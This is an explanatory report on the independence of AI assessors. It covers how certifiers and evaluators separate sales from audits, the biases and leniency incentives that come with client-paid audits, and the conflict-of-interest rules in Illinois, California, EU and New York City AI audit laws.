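# Separating testing and certification from sales in AI assurance: safeguards for independence and where they fail

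## Who assesses AI systems, who pays, and what a firewall is

AI assurance means checking AI systems, and the companies that build or run them, against stated requirements and reporting the results to the people who rely on them. Companies do some of this checking themselves, and assessors do the rest. An assessor is any outside organisation that tests, audits, evaluates or certifies an AI system or the company behind it. The company being assessed is the client, even if it doesn't pay. Usually the client both chooses and pays the assessor, which is known as the client-pays model. Commercial assessors employ salespeople to win and keep clients. A firewall is the set of rules and structures that keeps those salespeople, and commercial aims in general, from influencing tests, findings and certification decisions.

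### The vocabulary

People in the field use "test", "audit" and "evaluation" loosely, sometimes for the same piece of work. The most settled definitions are in ISO/IEC 17000, a vocabulary standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2020). Testing means determining some characteristic of a thing by a fixed procedure, such as counting how often a chatbot gives out weapon-making instructions over a thousand prompts. Auditing means gathering information and weighing it against requirements set beforehand. Certification is a third party's statement, made after an investigation, a review and a decision, that the requirements are fulfilled. Accreditation is an accreditation body's statement that a certifier is competent, impartial and consistent in its work.

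Evaluation is the broadest of these terms. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses it for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI models, systems or the organisations operating them. An evaluator can therefore report only that a model completed 40% of a set of hacking tasks, while an auditor must also compare that result with a claim or a standard.

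Assessments are also classified by who does them. In a first-party assessment, the developer examines its own product. A second-party assessor has a user's interest in the product, as a hospital does when it checks a diagnostic tool before buying it. A third-party assessor is independent of the provider and has no such interest. In ISO's terms, an outside consultant who runs a company's internal audits on its behalf and under its control is still doing first-party work. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser definition, which counts anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system as a third party. Read literally, this would include employees of the same company who work on other teams.

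Neither definition depends on who pays. ISO warns readers not to confuse these labels with the parties to a contract, so an assessor can take its whole fee from the developer and still be a third party. The same vocabulary distinguishes independence, which is freedom from another organisation's control, from impartiality, which is objectivity about the outcome. A certifier that no client owns or controls is independent in this sense but may still badly want the client to pass. That wish is a conflict of interest, which is a relationship or incentive that could bias an assessor's judgement, whether or not it does.

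In a report on AI accountability, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) judged self-assessment more mature than independent evaluation, and noted that a company has better access to the relevant material. But NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024) also warned that companies may judge themselves more leniently than an outsider would, and concluded that self-assessment was unlikely to be enough.

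### Three kinds of assessor

Certification bodies certify conformity with a published standard. For AI, the main standard is ISO/IEC 42001, which covers AI management systems, meaning the policies, risk assessments, responsibilities and records a company uses to govern its AI. ISO/IEC 17021-1 (ISO, 2015) sets general rules for bodies that certify management systems, and ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025), published in July 2025, adds rules specific to AI. Outsiders learn through accreditation whether a certifier follows these rules, but ISO's *How to become a certification body* leaves each certifier to decide whether to seek it.

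These certifiers get their income from the companies they certify, which ISO/IEC 17021-1 acknowledges as a potential threat to impartiality. Some also sell related services. The British certifier BSI, for example, offers training courses and support before the formal audit. Certifiers may not, however, sell consultancy, meaning specific advice or help in building the system or controls they later assess.

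An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers a company's management system, so a company can hold a valid one while selling a chatbot that no outsider has tested. The certificate must carry a notice that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. This requirement appears in NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), the checklist that India's accreditation board for certification bodies uses to vet certifiers.

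Audit and security firms do older and better-established work. They include accounting firms that report on a company's security controls under a scheme called SOC 2, and penetration testers, who attack a client's systems with its permission to find vulnerabilities. The client hires and pays them for each engagement. Brundage and colleagues found that such services were mature and widely used at the end of 2025, and that some leading AI developers were customers. Outside checks on problems specific to AI, such as theft of a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), were far less developed.

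Specialist evaluators study the models of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI. Apollo Research concentrates on deception by models and SecureBio on biological risks, while METR has reviewed a developer's own risk report. Most private evaluators are small non-profits. Brundage and colleagues estimate that METR has roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo 15 to 20. Governments also run evaluators. The largest, the UK's AI Security Institute, reported more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding. Including the government institutes, the specialist workforce probably totalled only a few hundred people.

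Private evaluators are funded by philanthropy and payments from frontier developers, while government institutes are funded by public budgets. Both depend on developers for access to unreleased models and internal information, and neither has an equivalent of ISO/IEC 42001 to work to. In September 2026 Krywko reported, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that no standard yet existed for a rigorous audit of a frontier model. That month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding evaluators in frontier developers, with access comparable to that of the developers' own risk teams.

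### The life of one certificate

Certification has the most explicit rules, so it is the easiest place to see where sales and assessment interact. For example, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants might contact a certifier because a large customer has asked for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

A salesperson, or an outside agent on commission, handles the enquiry and may be tempted to promise an easy certification process. Certifiers are not allowed to suggest that certification would be simpler, faster or cheaper with a particular consultancy's help, and ISO/IEC 17021-1 lists sales commissions as a possible source of threats to impartiality.

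Next, the sales side usually prepares a quotation. At the Irish certifier NSAI, the client requests a quotation before agreeing audit dates, and planning takes account of the scope of the AI work, the number of employees involved and the complexity of the systems. These factors drive the length of the audit and therefore its price, so a salesperson trying to undercut a rival has a reason to accept a low headcount or a narrow scope without asking many questions.

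Scoping should then pass to technical staff. The client submits a formal application that states, among other things, whether a consultant helped build its management system, and who. A reviewer at the certifier checks whether the certifier is competent to do the work and whether anything threatens its impartiality, then accepts or declines. The client proposes the scope, but the certifier must ensure it covers every significant process and risk relevant to the AI system. If the company left out its ranking model, the certifier should object. Under ISO/IEC 42006, whoever reviews the application, picks the auditors and sets the audit time must know ISO/IEC 42001 and the legal obligations around AI. In practice this excludes most salespeople, but one with the required knowledge could still do these tasks. The audit team may divide the calculated time among its members but may not cut the total.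 However, raising a price already sent to the client is awkward, so a low quotation can put pressure on the people who calculate the time.

The audit team conducts the audit itself. The client learns the auditors' names in advance and can object to any of them, and the certifier must change the team if the objection is valid. This is a legitimate protection, but it also gives an account manager a chance to pass on a client's preference for a more lenient auditor. In stage 1, the auditors read the documents and judge whether the company is ready. In stage 2, they interview staff, watch processes and sample records to check whether the company does what its documents describe. Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* puts stage 2 at three to nine days or more.

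Auditors record each failure to meet a requirement as a nonconformity, and grade it major if it affects the system's ability to achieve its intended results. They must not suggest causes or remedies. They present their findings and recommendation at a closing meeting. A client who dislikes a major nonconformity may well call the salesperson, who is often the person they know best at the certification body, and the salesperson may then press the auditors to grade it minor.

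People at the certifier other than the auditors review the audit and decide on certification. A reviewer checks that the evidence is sufficient, that the client has corrected any major nonconformity and that it has an acceptable plan for any minor ones. If the certifier cannot verify the correction of a major nonconformity within six months of the end of stage 2, the auditors have to repeat that stage. Then a person or committee makes the certification decision, the formal choice to grant or refuse the certificate. Nobody who carried out the audit may take part in this decision.

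That rule bars the auditors from making the certification decision but doesn't mention salespeople. European Accreditation, the association of European accreditation bodies, addressed this gap in *Question 34.4 Conflicts of Interest* (2017). The questioner imagined a sales agent, Mr Smith, who earns €100 when a client signs and another €500 if the client keeps its certificate through the first cycle. The €500 is a contingent fee, one that depends on the result of the assessment. The questioner asked whether Mr Smith could also audit that client or decide on its certificate. European Accreditation replied that no requirement specifically prevents a salesperson from doing so, but the general rules on conflicts of interest prevent it in Mr Smith's case because he is paid for a positive result. He might still work on clients he had not introduced, provided the certifier could show that no conflict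 existed. The clauses behind that answer are unchanged in NABCB's checklist of April 2026.

Once the company has its certificate, auditors return at least once each calendar year for a partial audit, called surveillance. The first visit is due within twelve months of the certification decision. The safeguards are weaker at this stage because the certifier may keep the certificate in force on the audit team leader's favourable conclusion alone, without a separate decision. It may do this only if the leader must refer serious problems to someone outside the audit and competent staff monitor the surveillance work. Much therefore depends on whether one auditor reports problems at a client that the sales staff hope to keep.

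Renewal falls in the third year, before the certificate expires. It requires a full audit and a new decision by people who did not carry out the audit. For the sales department, renewal is also a second sale, since the client can switch to another certifier. A salesperson who tells an auditor that one more major finding will lose the account has made the certifier's revenue a consideration in the assessment.

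### Why readers need a firewall

The customer who asked for the certificate sees almost none of the audit. The report goes to the certifier's client, the audited company, and the certifier must keep most of what it learned confidential, though it will confirm the certificate's status and scope on request. Publishing everything would not solve the problem because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, many details of AI safety and security are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. A certificate granted after a thorough audit looks the same as one granted to please a good client. Since readers cannot check the work, they rely on the assessor having nothing to gain from the result. ISO therefore bases the value of certification on public confidence and trust, and asks certifiers both to be impartial and to be seen as impartial.

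Under the client-pays model, an assessor always has something to gain. A firewall can at most keep that gain away from the people who test systems and decide on certification, and how well it does so depends on where the conflict of interest arises.

Some conflicts of interest affect individual staff. Mr Smith's €500 is one example, but others involve no money. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who told Krywko of having audited around 30 AI companies, worries that embedded evaluators will get a desk, go to the Friday drinks and find that the company's staff have become "almost your friends". An assessor can address these conflicts by changing which jobs its staff do, how it pays them and how long they stay with one client.

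Other conflicts belong to the assessing organisation as a whole, so reassigning staff does not remove them. ISO/IEC 17021-1 describes self-interest as a threat that can arise from "a person or body". The Italian accreditation body, Accredia (2020), gave the example of a certifier with so few clients that its revenue depends on keeping each one, or with a single client that matters more than all the rest. It listed closer surveillance and economic assessments among the responses. Even if such a certifier banned all conversation between sales staff and auditors, the auditors would still know whose fees cover their salaries. The separation also does not have to extend to the top of the organisation. Certifiers must identify who has overall authority for finances, contracts, impartiality and certification decisions, but as written the clause allows a single board or person to hold all four.

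## Mapping where commercial pressure enters an assessment

To keep commercial pressure away from its auditors, a certifier first has to find out where that pressure could reach them. Clause 5.2.3 of ISO/IEC 17021-1, which NABCB reproduces in its checklist, requires certifiers to identify, analyse, evaluate, treat, monitor and document, on an ongoing basis, the risks from conflicts of interest, including conflicts that their relationships create. This produces a register of threats to impartiality, which assessors outside the ISO system can also keep.

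### Building a threat register

If the same lead auditor has visited a client every year for six years, the certifier may learn of this from its own records or from the auditor, since it must require staff and contractors to reveal any conflict they know of. It then assesses how the relationship could affect the findings and how serious that would be, though the clause prescribes no scoring method. Next, it eliminates or minimises the threat, perhaps by appointing a new leader and keeping the old one on the team for a final year. Some familiarity remains, and the certifier must record it as residual risk, which top management reviews to decide whether it is acceptable. If a relationship poses an unacceptable threat, as when a wholly owned subsidiary asks its parent for a certificate, the certifier must refuse the work.

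The managers who accept a residual risk may also be responsible for the certifier's finances, so the clause adds an outside check. The certifier must consult interested parties, such as its clients, those clients' customers, regulators and consumer groups, and no single interest may predominate. The 2011 edition required a committee for safeguarding impartiality, but since 2015 a committee has been only one way to consult these parties, as European Accreditation noted in *Competence criteria and evaluation for members of committee for safeguarding impartiality*. The parties advise on impartiality, including how the public sees it, but clause 5.2.3 gives them no veto.

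A summary of the standard by the accreditation body IAS (2016) lists four types of threat: self-interest (money or other gains), self-review (assessing one's own earlier work), familiarity (trust that replaces checking), and intimidation (pressure from someone the assessor has reason to fear). These threats and the standard's warning about client payment are part of its principles, which ISO says are not auditable requirements in their own right. An accreditation body therefore cannot fault a certifier merely for taking a client's money, but it can fault one for failing to manage the risk.

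In December 2019, Accredia approved a table of threats that can serve as a model register. Each row gives the clause of the standard, the type of conflict, an example, a way to investigate it and a verdict on whether it is acceptable. A certifier's own version also needs the treatment for each threat, the residual risk and a record of management's review.

### Going through the sources

A note to clause 5.2.3 lists where commercial pressure can enter, beginning with ownership, governance and management. Accredia does not accept a certifier owning shares in a company it certifies, unless the holding is minor and was bought on the stock market. It also does not let certified companies own part of the certifier, except for public bodies and large clients whose stake is insignificant. Trade associations may be members of a certifier if its risk analysis covers the threat. Pressure from management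 can be less visible. For example, a director whose targets are all about sales growth could cut audit budgets across the board without mentioning a particular client.

Personnel threats come from people's other jobs and past jobs. In *Question 33.1 Impartiality*, European Accreditation considered several certifiers that relied on individually contracted auditors, most of whom also worked as consultants. People who move from auditing to the client's side bring knowledge of how auditors work. In *How auditees facilitate and influence the audit engagement*, Daoust and Malsch studied 36 former financial auditors who had made this move and found that they influenced audits by filtering information, bonding with the auditors, and teaching, coaching, questioning and monitoring them.

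McMaster University's *Rudeness is hurting auditors' ability to protect the public* concludes that rude clients get weaker audits. In the experiment it describes, 114 experienced auditors were given a scenario with either a rude or a neutral client and asked how likely they were to challenge an aggressive accounting choice. It also reports that a third of auditors said they had been bullied at some point in their careers.

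Accredia allows a certifier to share offices with a management-system consultancy if the two have different clients, or if none of the consultancy's own staff work there except secretarial and administrative employees.

A certifier must evaluate its sources of income and show that they do not compromise its impartiality. Accredia considers it acceptable for a certifier to have few clients, or one dominant client, if the certifier manages the situation in its risk analysis. Accredia's entry on this sets no maximum share of revenue.

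Contracts settle who controls the work. Brundage and colleagues found that frontier developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use their non-public information. An evaluator's register should therefore include clauses that let a developer delay a report or narrow its subject, even if the fee is fixed.

Training becomes a threat when a course turns into advice on one client's system, which would be consultancy. Marketing becomes a threat when a certifier presents its services as linked with a consultancy's. If a consultancy advertises that certification is easier with a particular certifier, that certifier must act to correct the claim. The last source of threats is sales commission or any "other inducement" for referring new clients, so the register should include consultants who collect finder's fees as well as salespeople.

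Outsiders have trouble checking such a register. Accredia's assessors look mainly at accounts and company records, and the table rates their check on shareholdings as low in effectiveness. According to the table, it is "almost impossible" in practice to find out from the accounts what other services a certifier has sold.

### How bias arises without corruption

A certifier's staff can disclose only the conflicts of interest they know about. Psychologists who study auditing argue that people often fail to notice when an interest has changed their judgement. *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, 2002; summarised by Martin, an accounting professor) makes this case, arguing that honest and meticulous auditors can distort audits without meaning to and that three features of the work allow this.

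Commercial pressure can enter an assessment through ambiguity, attachment and approval. Ambiguity leaves room to negotiate, and in one survey 67% of audit partners said they negotiated with at least half their clients over how to account for various items. An AI auditor faces similar ambiguity when deciding whether a missing risk assessment is a major or minor nonconformity. Attachment arises because companies dismiss auditors who deliver unfavourable reports. Approval matters because auditors mostly accept or reject what the client has proposed, and people tend to endorse a biased proposal more readily than they would make one themselves.

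Familiarity, delay and escalation then make the bias worse. A critical report hurts a known person immediately, while the harm from an unjustified pass is distant and uncertain. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) calls the gradual escalation "moral seduction" and gives a hypothetical example. In the first year, an auditor lets a borderline practice through. In the second, the client goes slightly too far, and objecting would cast doubt on the earlier decision. In the third, the auditor approves a clear violation to avoid admitting the previous errors, and by the fourth both sides are covering up.

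The most direct evidence comes from three experiments that Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) reported in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*. In the first, 139 auditors from a Big Four firm read five cases that accounting rules did not clearly settle; nine later withdrew their answers. Half were told that the company in the case had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Those told they worked for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the others (p = .037). Their own valuations also slightly favoured the company, but the paper reports that difference as not significant (p = .081). Auditors who had to make their own valuation before judging the company's were no less affected, which does not support the idea about approval.

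The eight-point gap is modest, but the manipulation was only a sentence about an imaginary employer, with no fee or future business at stake. The participants also had reason to be careful, because all had recently come from Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after the Enron scandal, and their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias".

The second experiment used 112 members of the public. Half acted as agents for the buyer or seller of a company, and half as the buyers and sellers themselves. Each agent gave a valuation that only the experimenter would see, and earned a bonus for coming close to an expert panel's figure of $14 million. Sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. Buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their estimates by $0.13 million, but they averaged $4.2 million below the experts.

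Some agents earned a flat fee, some a share of the outcome and some the chance of future business, but the type of pay made no significant difference to their private valuations. In the third experiment every agent received a flat fee and some never met their principal, yet the bias persisted. It was smaller on average among agents who never met their principal, but that difference could have been chance (p = .11). Each experiment had only 56 agents across six conditions, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect of pay or contact. Still, the results suggest that an auditor on a fixed salary who has no contact with the sales team may lean towards the client simply because they see the client as the party they serve.

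None of this shows how often real audits go wrong. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues acknowledged that they had only indirect evidence that clients' power to hire and fire auditors lowers audit quality. Later field studies belong to a separate debate. Nelson, a critic, wanted more data before any reform. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006) replied in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated* that doing nothing was the greater risk.

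### When leniency pays

Even an assessor free of unconscious bias can have a financial reason to be lenient. Suppose a hypothetical certifier has 40 clients that each pay $50,000 a year, and one fails its renewal audit. If the certifier refuses the certificate, it loses the client and $150,000 in fees over three years. If it passes the client anyway, it keeps the fees but risks discovery by its accreditation body, a regulator or a journalist. In this example, discovery would cost it $1.5 million in legal claims and lost business.

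The expected cost of wrongly passing a system is the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty, which here is $1.5 million. At a 5% chance, the expected cost is $75,000, which is less than the $150,000 in fees the certifier would lose by refusing, so leniency is profitable. At 20%, the expected cost rises to $300,000 and leniency loses money. The certifier breaks even at 10%, the lost fees divided by the penalty.

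Suppose instead that total revenue is the same but one client supplies 30% of it, or $600,000 a year. Losing that client for three years would cost $1.8 million, which is more than the penalty, so leniency would be more profitable even if detection were certain.

| | Ordinary client | Client with 30% of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Annual fee | $50,000 | $600,000 |
| Fees lost over three years | $150,000 | $1.8 million |
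| Leniency pays if the chance of detection is below | 10% | any chance, even 100% |
| The same, if 40% of fees are profit | 4% | 48% |

The last row is more realistic, because a certifier that loses a client also saves the cost of auditing it. The calculations also assume that every refused client leaves. If half of them corrected the problem and stayed, the expected loss and the break-even chance would both halve.

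A larger penalty helps, but it doesn't remove the difference between the clients. Suppose discovery would destroy the whole business. The certifier keeps 70% of its revenue if it refuses the large client, and all of it if it passes the client and nobody finds out. Leniency yields more expected revenue whenever the chance of detection is below 30%, the client's share of revenue. For one of 40 equal clients, the threshold is 2.5%.

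This is why some economists expected large audit firms to resist pressure better than small ones. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues found the research on firm size inconclusive, and noted that a partner's career can depend on a single account even when the firm's survival does not. At the invented certifier, an account manager with five of the 40 clients would lose a fifth of their portfolio if one left. People also tend to gamble when the alternative is a certain loss, so they may choose leniency even when it has the worse expected outcome.

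A firewall changes this calculation for the individual auditor but not for the certifier. If an auditor used to receive a $2,000 bonus for every client that renewed, abolishing the bonus removes that reason to pass a client. The certifier still stands to lose $150,000 by refusing and faces the same chance of a $1.5 million penalty. Its managers can act on those figures without talking to the auditor about the client, for example by deciding whom to promote and who audits which client. Changing the certifier's incentives requires raising the chance of detection, raising the penalty or limiting the revenue that a disappointed client can take away.

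Arthur Andersen had an internal Professional Standards Group to hold its auditors to high standards. According to Moore and Loewenstein (2004), the group lost influence as the firm's salespeople gained it. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues write that the firm's top leaders overruled the group's recommendations on the Enron account.

### Grades of independence

An assessor's incentives depend on who appoints and pays it, so assessments can be graded on that basis. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes a scale from 0 to 3 for "principal independence", which concerns who controls the auditor.

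| Grade | Who controls the assessor | AI examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The people who run the system, or the system itself, review their own work | A product team testing its own chatbot |
| 1 | A second team in the same organisation and reporting line | An internal red team; "internal control" under the EU AI Act |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the client engages and pays | ISO/IEC 42001 certification; SOC 2 reports; most third-party algorithmic audits |
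| 3 | A third party appoints and pays the assessor, which has enforceable rights of access | An auditor that a regulator appoints and pays |

Ghanem and Al-Bander put the AI Act's internal control at grade 1, most third-party algorithmic audits at grade 2, and notified bodies at grade 3. Notified bodies are the outside organisations that assess some high-risk systems under the Act. Their grade is doubtful because Article 43 generally lets the provider choose its notified body, and an assessor that the provider chooses and pays meets the definition of grade 2.

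Specialist evaluators of frontier models are hard to grade because grade 3 combines appointment, payment and access. An evaluator may take no fee from the developer, but if the developer can withdraw access, the evaluator lacks the enforceable rights that grade 3 requires.

The full protocol also grades whether the auditor and client rely on the same AI models and tools, which would give them the same blind spots, and whether the client could have altered the evidence. An audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades, so even an audit by a regulator's appointee gets 0 overall if the auditor checks a system using that system's own model and self-reported logs.

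The paper also estimates what better independence would achieve, assuming that an internal team reports 60% of the faults it catches, an outside firm paid by the client 90%, and an auditor appointed and paid by a third party 100%. In one example, moving from a client-paid firm to a regulator's appointee raises the worst-case rate of finding and reporting faults from 77.3% to 85.9%. That gain comes entirely from the step from 90% to 100%, and Ghanem and Al-Bander state that they assumed these values rather than measured them.

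The scale is also coarse in the range where most commercial work falls. A certifier that earns equal revenue from 40 clients and one that earns 30% of its revenue from the company it is auditing both receive grade 2, whether or not they have a firewall.

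## What the law requires of an independent AI auditor

Most laws that define an independent AI auditor let the client choose and pay the auditor. They regulate other ties between the two, such as shareholdings, bonuses, side contracts and job offers, but differ widely in which ones they forbid. Each law covers only the audits it names, so usually none of them covers an ordinary ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

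### Illinois

Illinois is so far the only American state that requires frontier developers to hire an outside auditor, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The comparable laws in California and New York only require developers to describe how they use third parties. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls this a policy commitment rather than an audit mandate.

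Illinois enacted SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in July 2026. Its audit requirement applies to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, with their affiliates, earned over $500 million in the previous year. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after first meeting these criteria if that is later, such a company must retain a third-party auditor every year to check whether it has published a safety framework, followed it and reported on its new models as the Act requires. Because the company writes the framework, the auditor is largely checking whether it kept its own commitments. The Act does not require the auditor to test any model.

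A developer may not retain an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor for its services, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the results of the audit.

The Act does not define "financial interest". Suppose an audit firm charges a developer $400,000 for an audit and earns another $4 million from it for security consulting. The firm owns no shares in the developer, but it could lose a lot of income if it displeased the developer. A court might treat the consulting contract as a financial interest or as ordinary payment for services, and the Act has no separate rule on other services that would settle the question. The Act also does not require auditors to rotate, and it does not prevent the lead auditor from joining the developer a month after signing the report. The rule on contingent fees is tighter. It covers "any payment",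 so a developer could not hide a bonus for a clean audit inside the consulting contract.

The Act relies more on disclosure. The audit report must name the people who worked on it, describe the firm's procedures for managing conflicts of interest and disclose any conflicts those people have. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. Readers could learn that an auditor used to work for the developer, which the Act allows. The developer makes the redactions itself, on grounds such as trade secrets or security, and must explain them as far as those grounds permit.

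The Attorney General can seek penalties from the developer of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, including for failing to have the required audit. The Act sets no penalty for an auditor who conceals a conflict of interest, and no agency vets auditors before they start work.

### California

California, by contrast, chose to regulate auditors without requiring anyone to hire them. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills that CIO Dive describes as a framework for independent evaluation and audits of AI models.

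The first, set out in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), creates the status of "independent verification organisation". By 1 January 2028 the state's Government Operations Agency must write the criteria for granting it and the procedures for suspending or ending it. A designated organisation may accept "reasonable market rates" from the company it assesses, but not a contingent fee. The agency must also consider whether the organisation manages its conflicts of interest and is free of the client's control. Each year the organisation must report changes in its governance or funding that affect its independence. SB 813 has no specific rule on consultancy, rotation or job moves, though the agency could add them to its criteria.

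The law states that no developer has to engage such an organisation. Earlier versions gave developers a strong reason to do so. In one, certification would have been an affirmative defence in lawsuits over harm the AI had caused; in a later one, it would have created a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. Under the enacted law, the fact that an audit took place is relevant in such a lawsuit but not conclusive. This makes designation less valuable to developers, but it also reduces the commercial pressure on assessors, since clients have less to gain from a lenient assessor.

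AB 1405, the second law, reaches more auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without joining a public registry. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines a covered audit as an audit of internal controls, processes or systems necessary for compliance with state law. An earlier version of SB 813 had a broader definition that, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, included assessments against an "advanced safety standard". Under AB 1405 as enacted, an evaluator that measures whether a model can help someone build a weapon, without auditing the developer's controls, may not need to register.

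A registered auditor must decline a client if it has a financial, business, employment or other interest that would "reasonably be expected to impair" its independence. Reasonable pay for the audit does not by itself count as such an interest. Until August 2026, the bill banned every financial interest in the client except the audit fee. The new wording covers more kinds of relationship, but someone has to judge each one. The $4 million consulting contract would have been hard to defend under the old wording, but the firm can now argue that it keeps its consultants well away from its auditors.

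AB 1405 also forbids auditors to evaluate systems, processes or controls that they "materially designed, developed, implemented, or operated" for the client. Despite this ban on self-review, it requires auditors to describe, where appropriate, measures that would fix each deficiency. An auditor in California who proposes a monitoring system one year may have to judge that system the next, and it is unclear from the statute whether the proposal counts as design. Illinois also expects any recommendations to appear in the report, whereas ISO's rules forbid certification auditors to suggest remedies.

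AB 1405 does not expressly ban contingent fees, though a fee payable only on a favourable result would probably fail the general test. SB 813 does ban them explicitly, but only for the work of designated organisations. Auditors report to the client, and AB 1405 does not require them to publish their reports or disclose their conflicts to readers.

### How California's 12-month employment bars shrank

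AB 1405, as introduced by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan in February 2025, barred an auditor from accepting a job with a client for 12 months after completing the audit. In April 2025 legislators added a ban on auditing any company that had employed the auditor in the previous 12 months. Both bans stayed in the bill until the Senate rewrote it on 25 August 2026.

The rewrite replaced the 12-month wait after an audit with a rule that an individual may not seek, negotiate for or accept a job with the client while taking part in the audit. An auditor could sign a report and open job talks with the client days later. The rule prohibits explicit negotiations during the audit but does little about an auditor who doesn't want to upset the client because they hope for an offer later.

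The bar on recent employees remains in a narrower form. A firm may not assign anyone whom the client employed in the past 12 months in a role with material responsibility for, or participation in, the subject of the audit. A former safety engineer would have to wait before auditing the safety controls they worked on, but a former salesperson would not.

Five days later, the Senate passed the bill by 29 votes to 10 and the Assembly agreed to the changes by 60 to 6. The analysis given to Assembly members listed three Senate amendments: the delay to 2029, an exemption for accountants and a limited power to investigate misconduct. The list did not mention that the 12-month wait had been removed, and neither that analysis nor the Senate's explained why. One possible reason is that the field has only a few hundred specialist evaluators. Many of them might expect to work at a frontier developer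 at some point, so a one-year ban could have discouraged people from becoming auditors.

The rewrite also deleted an explicit ban on knowingly making a material misrepresentation in an audit report. Auditors must instead sign a statement that they followed the law's requirements, and general laws against fraud still apply.

Licensed accountants and accounting firms must register, but AB 1405 treats them as meeting its independence standards if they follow California's accountancy law, the code of conduct of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants and that body's attestation standards. The exemption extends to a firm's employees working within the scope of its permit, and it also covers the requirement that the audit team have the necessary specialised expertise. Accountants still have their profession's own detailed independence rules, but an accounting firm and another firm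 doing the same AI audit could face different rules on, for example, hiring someone from the client.

The routes also differ in who investigates. If someone reports an ordinary auditor, the Government Operations Agency may investigate, remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case to the Attorney General. It must first give the auditor a chance to correct or contest the violation. If the agency finds that an accountant broke the law, it notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which then investigates separately. AB 1405 itself sets no fine for either group.

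### The European Union

Two EU laws set independence requirements for different kinds of audit. Article 31 of the AI Act governs notified bodies, which assess certain high-risk systems before they go on sale. Article 37 of the Digital Services Act governs yearly audits of the largest online platforms and search engines.

Article 31 requires a notified body to be independent of the provider whose system it assesses, of anyone else with an economic interest in that system, and of the provider's competitors. The body, its top managers and its assessors may not be directly involved in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems, or represent those who are. They must also avoid any activity that could conflict with their independence of judgement, particularly consultancy. Read literally, the ban on design work covers any high-risk system, whereas California's self-review rule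 covers only work for the client being audited.

Article 31 also requires a notified body to document and apply procedures that safeguard impartiality, which makes some kind of firewall a legal duty. It has no rule on rotation and no waiting period for people who change jobs. More surprisingly, it does not mention contingent fees, although the EU's general template for product laws, Decision 768/2008, forbids paying assessors according to the number or results of their assessments. To challenge such pay, a regulator would have to rely on the broader duty of impartiality or on the technical standards that notified bodies follow.

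Few AI systems need a notified body. The Act lists eight areas of high-risk use, and in seven of them, including employment, education and credit scoring, the provider checks its own system. The company selling software that ranks job applicants would therefore need no outside assessor under the Act. The exception is biometrics, such as remote face recognition, though even there a provider that has fully applied the relevant harmonised standards (technical standards the EU has officially recognised) may assess itself. If no such standards exist, or the provider has not fully applied them, it must use a notified body. AI in products such as medical devices follows the assessment rules for those products, which often require a notified body. General-purpose models have separate rules, under which developers must evaluate the riskiest models but need not hire a notified body to do so.

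The rules for notified bodies have applied since 2 August 2025, but the obligations that create demand for their services start later. Amendments in 2026 delayed these obligations from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the eight listed areas, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. National authorities designate and monitor notified bodies, and can suspend or withdraw a designation.

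Article 37 of the Digital Services Act sets more exact rules for platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. The audits cover their recommendation algorithms, among other systems, and the platform pays for them. To qualify, an audit firm must have no conflict of interest with the platform or any company connected to it, and must meet three specific conditions.

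An auditor must not have sold the companies it audits any non-audit services related to the matters under audit in the 12 months before the audit begins, and it must promise not to do so for 12 months after the audit ends. It must not have audited them under the Act for more than ten consecutive years. Its fee must not depend on the result. Under the 12-month rule, for example, a firm that finished redesigning a video platform's process for assessing risks to children in March 2026 could not begin auditing that process until March 2027. It could sell the platform unrelated tax advice throughout, however large the contract, unless the general ban on conflicts of interest prevented this.

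Article 37's ten-year limit is long enough for familiarity to build up. It applies to the firm, which does not have to change the people on its audit team. The audit report must include a declaration of interests. The platform sends the report to the European Commission and its national regulator. It also publishes a version within three months of receiving the report, and may remove confidential information from that version.

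### New York City's experience

Local Law 144, in force since 2023, is the oldest of these laws and the only AI-specific one whose enforcement outsiders have studied in any depth. It bars employers in New York City from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results.

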